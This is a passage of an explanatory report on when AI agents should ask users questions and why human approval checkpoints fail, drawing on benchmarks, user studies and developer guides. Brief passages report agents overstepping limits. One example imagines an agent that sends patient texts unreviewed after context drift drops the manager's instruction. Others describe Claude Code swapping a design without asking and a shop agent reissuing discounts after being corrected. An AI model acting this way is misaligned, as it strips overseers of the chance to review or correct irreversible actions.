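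A harder limit is that training with CIGAsk or with Deng and colleagues' method requires the right answer or the user's true goal. CIGAsk also requires a label for every ambiguous request. Li, Wu and Meng suggest replacing the labels with a measure of how much a model's answers disagree with each other. That measure would miss cases where a model interprets a request the same way every time, as coding models often did.

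When users have not yet discovered what they want, there is no right answer for a reply to make more probable. If seeing a draft timetable changes what a manager wants, a reward based on her original goal would give the agent no credit for the draft, and might even penalise it.

CLEAT compares asking with carrying on by running the same conversation several times from the same point. At the planned settings, training would involve up to 9,600 such runs (five runs of each of 16 conversations, in each of 120 steps). In principle, the comparison doesn't need a right answer, because it could use the manager's own satisfaction as the result. But the manager can't start again with the same wishes each time, as a simulated user can, because she will remember the timetable she has just seen.

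## Where a human checkpoint helps, and where it fails

Training can make a model more likely to ask questions, but asking takes time, and a question's value depends on the reply. The clinic manager may be asleep, leave out the one fact that matters, or approve a plan she hasn't read.

### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent that finds a gap in its instructions can ask about it, carry on and tell the user what it assumed, or carry on silently. Asking pays when the expected gain exceeds the cost of the interruption:

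(chance of error without asking − chance of error after asking) × cost of an error > cost of interrupting.

Suppose the clinic's agent has to choose an appointment length and is 80% sure that fifteen minutes is right. Asking the manager would take 30 minutes of staff time, including the delay, and leave a 5% chance of error because she might misunderstand the question. The agent needs the appointment length for two steps.

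The first step is to draft a timetable. If the figure is wrong, correcting it takes 10 minutes if the manager catches it in the draft, and 60 minutes if nobody catches it until the staff start using the timetable. She has a 90% chance of catching an assumption stated at the top, which takes her a minute to read, and no chance of catching an unstated one.

The second step is to text the new times to 400 patients. A wrong figure would then waste 3,000 minutes on phone calls and missed appointments, and nobody can unsend the messages. The table shows the expected number of minutes lost with each choice.

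| | Draft the timetable | Text the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on silently | 0.2 × 60 = 12 | 0.2 × 3,000 = 600 |
| State the assumption and carry on | 1 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60) = 4 | 1 + 600 = 601 |
| Ask first | 30 + 0.05 × 60 = 33 | 30 + 0.05 × 3,000 = 180 |

The agent should state its assumption in the draft and ask before it sends the texts. Stating the assumption is useless for the texts because the manager reads it too late. The agent would have to be at least 94% sure of the figure to justify texting without asking.

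The rule's weak point is that the agent has to estimate its own chance of error. If it puts its chance of being right at 95% when the true figure is 80%, asking will appear to gain nothing, and it will skip a checkpoint that might have caught the mistake. The expected time lost will then be 600 minutes instead of 180.

Agents may also give more weight to the burden of interrupting a user than to the harm an error could do. In one set of workplace tests, an agent asked less than half as many questions when the researchers told it that the user was very busy. But the coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested acted almost as often when a mistake would be irreversible as when it would be contained. The models and tasks differed, so this comparison is only a hint.

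An agent can also make interruptions cheaper, by putting several questions in one message or by working on something else while it waits.

### Proceed and document, or check in

Model developers give different advice about what an agent should do by default. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* (2025) offers a prompt for developers who want fewer interruptions. The prompt tells the agent to "decide what the most reasonable assumption is, proceed with it, and document it" instead of asking people to confirm its assumptions.

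There is a good case for letting the model proceed without asking. Many gaps are harmless, and the user may be away for hours. A user who doesn't yet know what she wants may also learn more from a draft than from a question she can't answer. Cursor, a company whose code editor was an early test site for GPT-5, found that the model's pauses needlessly disrupted long tasks. It told the model to make changes without asking first, since the editor shows every change as a proposal that the user can reject. Mistakes there are easy to undo, as in the first column of the table.

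OpenAI's prompt tells the agent not to ask because it "can always adjust later", which is true when it is writing a draft but not after it has sent a text message. In the next paragraph of the guide, OpenAI recommends that a shopping agent ask at a much lower level of uncertainty before a payment than before a search, and that a coding agent do the same before deleting a file. But this advice is for the developer, and one who copies only the prompt gives the agent a general ban on asking, with no exception for payments.

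The case for checking in is that an early mistake affects everything after it. When Claude Code replaced a tree search with a more familiar design, for example, a short question would have taken far less work than the experiments that followed. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, argues more generally that people should stay involved because they can supply context and refine a vague goal as the work goes on. It concedes that researchers rarely measure how much of people's time and effort this takes.

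Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity" but avoid needless check-ins on simple tasks, which are listed among the habits that make a model annoying. Claude should also raise concerns before starting a task, as a surgeon should decline an operation instead of stopping halfway through. In unclear situations, it should accept "a worse expected outcome for a reduction in variance". An agent that followed this last principle would sometimes ask even when asking is not quite worthwhile under the rule above.

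OpenAI's later guides are closer to this position than the 2025 prompt. Singh and Okcular (2025), in *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, suggest that the model either ask one to three questions or offer several interpretations with labelled assumptions. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* (2026) reserves questions for missing information that would "materially change the answer or create meaningful risk". This puts the rule above in words but leaves out the downside of interrupting.

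The newest guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra asks for clarification more often than earlier models, which tended to make assumptions. The guide also supplies prompts to reduce these questions, evidently because some developers find them inconvenient. One prompt tells the model to do all the reversible work first and ask for approval at the end, so that the user approves "a concrete, reviewable result".

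Both companies want agents to ask about choices that matter and leave trivial ones alone, but they differ on the default and on timing. Approval at the end works well for a timetable that takes ten minutes to draft, but poorly for a six-day research project, because by then the agent has used up the budget. Neither company's guidance includes an experiment comparing the results of the two policies. Cursor's experience shows that pauses annoyed people, but not how many mistakes the pauses would have prevented.

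### Asking about the facts that change the plan

To follow the rule, an agent has to work out which of the things it doesn't know would change its decision. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) treat this as a separate skill, "selective escalation". *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures it with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vans and scheduling staff. The agent gets a request and some outdated records, and it can question an operator, played by a person or a model, who knows the current facts.

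In one task, the agent plans a morning of door-to-door rides for two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. According to the records, vehicle 1 has to be back by 11:40, but the operator knows that today it is 10:00. To calculate what this fact is worth, Tang and colleagues first define the loss of a plan:

loss = (cost of the plan − cost of the best plan) / cost of the best plan,

up to a maximum of 1. A plan that nobody can carry out has a loss of 1. The value of knowing a fact, which they call its regret, is then

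regret = the smallest, over all plans, of the larger of two losses: the loss if the fact is true and the loss if it is false.

The regret of vehicle 1's deadline is 0.353. A plan that brings the vehicle back by 10:00 works whether the deadline is 10:00 or 11:40, but it is 35.3% longer than necessary if the deadline is 11:40. An agent that doesn't ask can do no better than this in the worst case. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40. The regret of this deadline is zero, although it sounds just as important, because the same plan is best whether or not the vehicle has to be back by then.

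A fact can matter even less than its effect on profit suggests. In a task about blending sweets, correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the factory loses the money whether or not the agent asks about the price.

The value of a question also changes as the agent learns more. Once the agent knows all the other facts, the regret of vehicle 1's deadline falls to 0.007, while the regret of a 25-minute limit on each ride rises from zero to 0.141. An agent therefore can't rank its questions once at the start and work down the list.

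Four models attempted all the tasks with a simulated operator. When the facts were missing, their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when the researchers supplied every fact. After a rejection, a model could revise its plan up to twice.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan impossible | Last plan impossible | Learned: facts that change the plan | Learned: similar facts that don't |
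|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% | 3% | 0% |

The failure rates partly reflect the test's design. The researchers wrote the hidden facts to upset plans based on the records, and the operator refuses to answer open questions such as "any other constraints?" A human planner would probably start with that question, and a real dispatcher would answer it. The researchers excluded open questions because one reply could reveal all the hidden facts. The percentages therefore don't measure how often an agent's plans would fail at a real depot.

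The last two columns of the table are more informative, because the operator treats both kinds of fact alike. The models were only slightly more likely to learn the facts that mattered than similar facts that didn't. Asking more often did not help GPT-6.1 Sol choose better questions. On 17 of the larger tasks, it asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the others.

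No human planners attempted the tasks for comparison, and people might find it just as hard to see which deadline matters among dozens. But the agents could have used their software to check, by moving vehicle 1's deadline, solving the problem again and seeing whether the best plan changed. Tang and colleagues suggest ranking questions in this way. The clinic's agent could do something similar with its booking log, for example by checking whether the timetable changes much if appointments take twenty minutes. It would still have to think of the right question, and it couldn't learn from any calculation that the manager cares about phone calls.

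GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked any questions, yet its final plans were impossible 40% less often than its first ones. A rejection signaled that something was wrong, and the model tried again. Showing someone a draft can therefore help even an agent that is bad at asking questions. This worked mainly on the smaller tasks. On the 17 larger ones, each of the four models still had an average loss of at least 0.77 after revising.

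### What real people leave out

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planner. They had notes listing the day's facts and wrote their replies in their own words. The program could show them whether each plan would work.

When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. They often just told the agent the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated user, a model with the same notes and a short prompt, left out the fact in 7% of such replies.

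Many of the experiments in earlier sections used simulated users, which is a problem because a simulated user who rejects a draft usually gives the reason. The agent can then fix the plan without asking anything. With a real person, it would often have to ask what was wrong, and an agent trained on simulated replies may never learn to do that.

Yet the effect on the plans was smaller than these figures suggest, and it went in both directions.

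| Operator | First plan impossible | Last plan impossible |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32.9% | 7.6% |
| Ordinary simulated user | 48.5% | 6.1% |

The agent's first plans were better when it talked to people than when it talked to a simulated user. People revealed slightly more facts per reply (1.36 compared with 1.24), even though their replies were about a third shorter. The final plans were slightly worse with people, failing in 6 of 79 sessions, compared with 4 of 66 runs with the simulated user.

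So some results from simulated users are more reliable than others. The 43% describes reactions to a wrong plan, not answers to direct questions, so it casts more doubt on experiments in which an agent improves its work through feedback than on those in which it asks for a particular detail, as agents with an asking tool did in the workplace tests. Comparisons between two agents that faced the same simulated user are also more reliable than estimates of how much either would gain from a real user.

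The researchers then built a second simulated user from the human sessions. It left out the correcting fact 48% of the time, much as people did. When they swapped it in on 24 tasks, perfect final plans rose from 17 to 20, but impossible ones rose from 3 to 4. With one run per task, these differences could easily be due to chance.

The participants were stand-ins for dispatchers, and it is hard to tell which way this biases the 43%. They had nothing at stake if a van came back late, so they may have explained less than a dispatcher would. But they could also see whether a plan worked, and a busy dispatcher who couldn't might approve a bad plan instead of rejecting it. Zou and colleagues warn that simulated users miss the variety of real human feedback, and 19 people can show only a little of that variety.

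### Who should lead when there is no right answer

In Ask2Decide, the operator has the missing facts. When someone is still developing an idea, there may be nothing to look up or remember, and a checkpoint has a different purpose. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested what happens when either the person or the model leads this kind of work.

The experiment randomly assigned people to one of five ways of finding a new use for part of a car, such as its cameras or speakers, and 486 people remained after exclusions. One group worked without a model, and the other four used GPT-4.1. In the model-led group, each person wrote an idea of at most ten words, and the model rewrote it. In the question group, the model offered three alternatives based on analogies from other fields, then asked questions to help the person develop the one they chose. The suggestion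 group got alternatives and tips, and the last group had an ordinary chat with the model.

Four people from a car maker's innovation department rated each idea for originality and usefulness. Diversity is the average distance in meaning between an idea and the others in its group. Participants rated their sense of ownership from 1 to 7 and their mental workload from 0 to 100.

| Way of working | Quality | Diversity | Ownership | Workload |
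|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57.4 |
| Model rewrites the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 40.9 |
| Model asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60.0 |
| Model makes suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58.3 |
| Ordinary chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50.0 |

The model-led group produced better ideas than people working alone and found the task easiest, but rewriting made the ideas more alike, and people felt less ownership of the results. The question group also did better than people working alone. Compared with the model-led group, its ideas were more diverse and its members felt more ownership, but they had to work harder.

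More human control isn't better on every measure. People who worked alone had the most control and the strongest sense of ownership, but their work had the lowest average quality. The suggestion group reported nearly as much effort as the question group, but its work wasn't significantly better than that of people who worked alone.

It is unclear whether rewriting produces better ideas than questions do. Maier and colleagues compared each with working alone, but not with each other. The two averages differ by 0.15, about 1.4 standard errors, so the difference could well be due to chance.

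A second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students, supports most of the pattern. Questions and rewriting improved quality by almost the same amount, and a single rewrite again produced less diverse ideas than questions did. But when the model developed the idea over several steps, with people choosing between its proposals, the ideas were not significantly less diverse than those in the question group. Some of the loss of diversity may therefore come from rewriting everything at once rather than from letting the model lead.

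The label "human-led" also overstates people's role, because the model supplied the three alternatives in the question group. Its questions prompted people to think of something new, so they were not clarifying questions, which ask for information the user already has.

How much these results matter depends on who wants the work. The clinic manager would gain from a better plan and might not care whether it resembled other clinics' plans, but a health service that wanted a hundred clinics to try different ideas would care a lot. Ownership could also matter to the manager, since she has to persuade the doctors to adopt the plan, but the researchers didn't test whether people who felt more ownership did more with their ideas.

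### Approval without reading

A human checkpoint doesn't help if the person approves everything. Maier and colleagues read 20 of the model-led conversations and found that 90% of the participants accepted the rewritten idea without developing it further. This did no harm, because the ideas were mostly good and a bad one had no consequences. The same habit is dangerous when the person is approving a text that an agent is about to send to 400 patients.

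Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents encourage people to approve work without checking it carefully. An agent can produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can check them, and then repeatedly ask for permission to continue. After enough of these requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve (approval fatigue). People also tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and to agree more readily with a decision if they see it before forming their own view.

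The worked example shows how much this matters. Asking before the texts had an expected cost of 180 minutes when the manager read the question. Suppose that when she doesn't read it, she just approves the agent's figure. If she reads half of such requests, the expected cost is

30 + (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05) × 3,000 = 405.

If she reads one in ten, it is 585, barely better than the 600 minutes for not asking at all.

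A manager may therefore catch more mistakes if an agent asks for approval less often. Suppose the agent takes 200 steps in a day, ten of them irreversible, and the manager has time to read 20 requests properly. If the agent asks about every step and the requests all look alike, each irreversible step has a 10% chance of being read properly. If it asks about only those ten, she can read them all. Even if the software fails to recognise two of them as irreversible, she still reads the other eight, or 80%.

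This supports OpenAI's advice to let agents take reversible steps without asking. But if the agent seeks approval only for a finished result, as OpenAI also advises, the user sees the agent's answer before forming their own, and people agree too readily in that situation. A manager given a complete timetable may check whether the appointments overlap and never ask whether the timetable was the right thing to work on. Asking her at the start which wait she means avoids this, because there is no answer yet for her to accept.

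Mitchell and colleagues also think that people get worse at checking over time. They cite Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that operators lose the skills they need to step in as an automated system takes over more of the work. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. If the manager stops making timetables herself, she will slowly get worse at spotting a bad one.

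Much of the evidence in Mitchell and colleagues' position paper comes from other kinds of automation or from people's own reports. The paper makes a good case that approval can become a formality, but it gives no figure for how often this happens with agents. Its proposed remedies include pausing deliberately at important points, rotating the people who check, and practicing the work unaided. These are sensible, but they take time, which the agent was probably meant to save.

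According to Zou and colleagues, one advantage of human involvement is that a supervisor can often be named as the responsible party. Holding the supervisor responsible is fair only if they had a real chance to catch the mistake. Someone who has to approve 200 steps a day may be held responsible for mistakes they had little control over.

### Rules that drop out of view

A checkpoint can also fail before anyone can approve anything. Suppose the manager writes "show me the messages before you send them" at the start of a two-week job. If the instruction exists only in the conversation, it will be among the first things the harness drops or summarises when the model's context window fills up. If the summary covers the timetable but omits the instruction, the agent may send the texts without review, treating that as part of the job.

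This would be context drift, and the agent would be unlikely to notice it because agents rarely ask about missing prohibitions. People could remind Luna, the agent managing the San Francisco shop, of the attendance rules it had forgotten, but they can't take back a text message once it has been sent.

Putting the checkpoint in the software is safer, as in the first phase of Anthropic's office shop, where the agent could not pay suppliers itself. The clinic could likewise give its agent a tool that drafts messages but let only the manager send them. This works for actions somebody can list in advance, such as payments, deletions and messages. It is harder to apply to a change of plan, because the agent needs no special tool to replace a tree search with another design.

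Even a correction that reaches the agent may not last. In the office shop, the discounts came back after the agent was corrected. To prevent that, somebody would have had to keep watching the prices or take away the agent's ability to issue discount codes.
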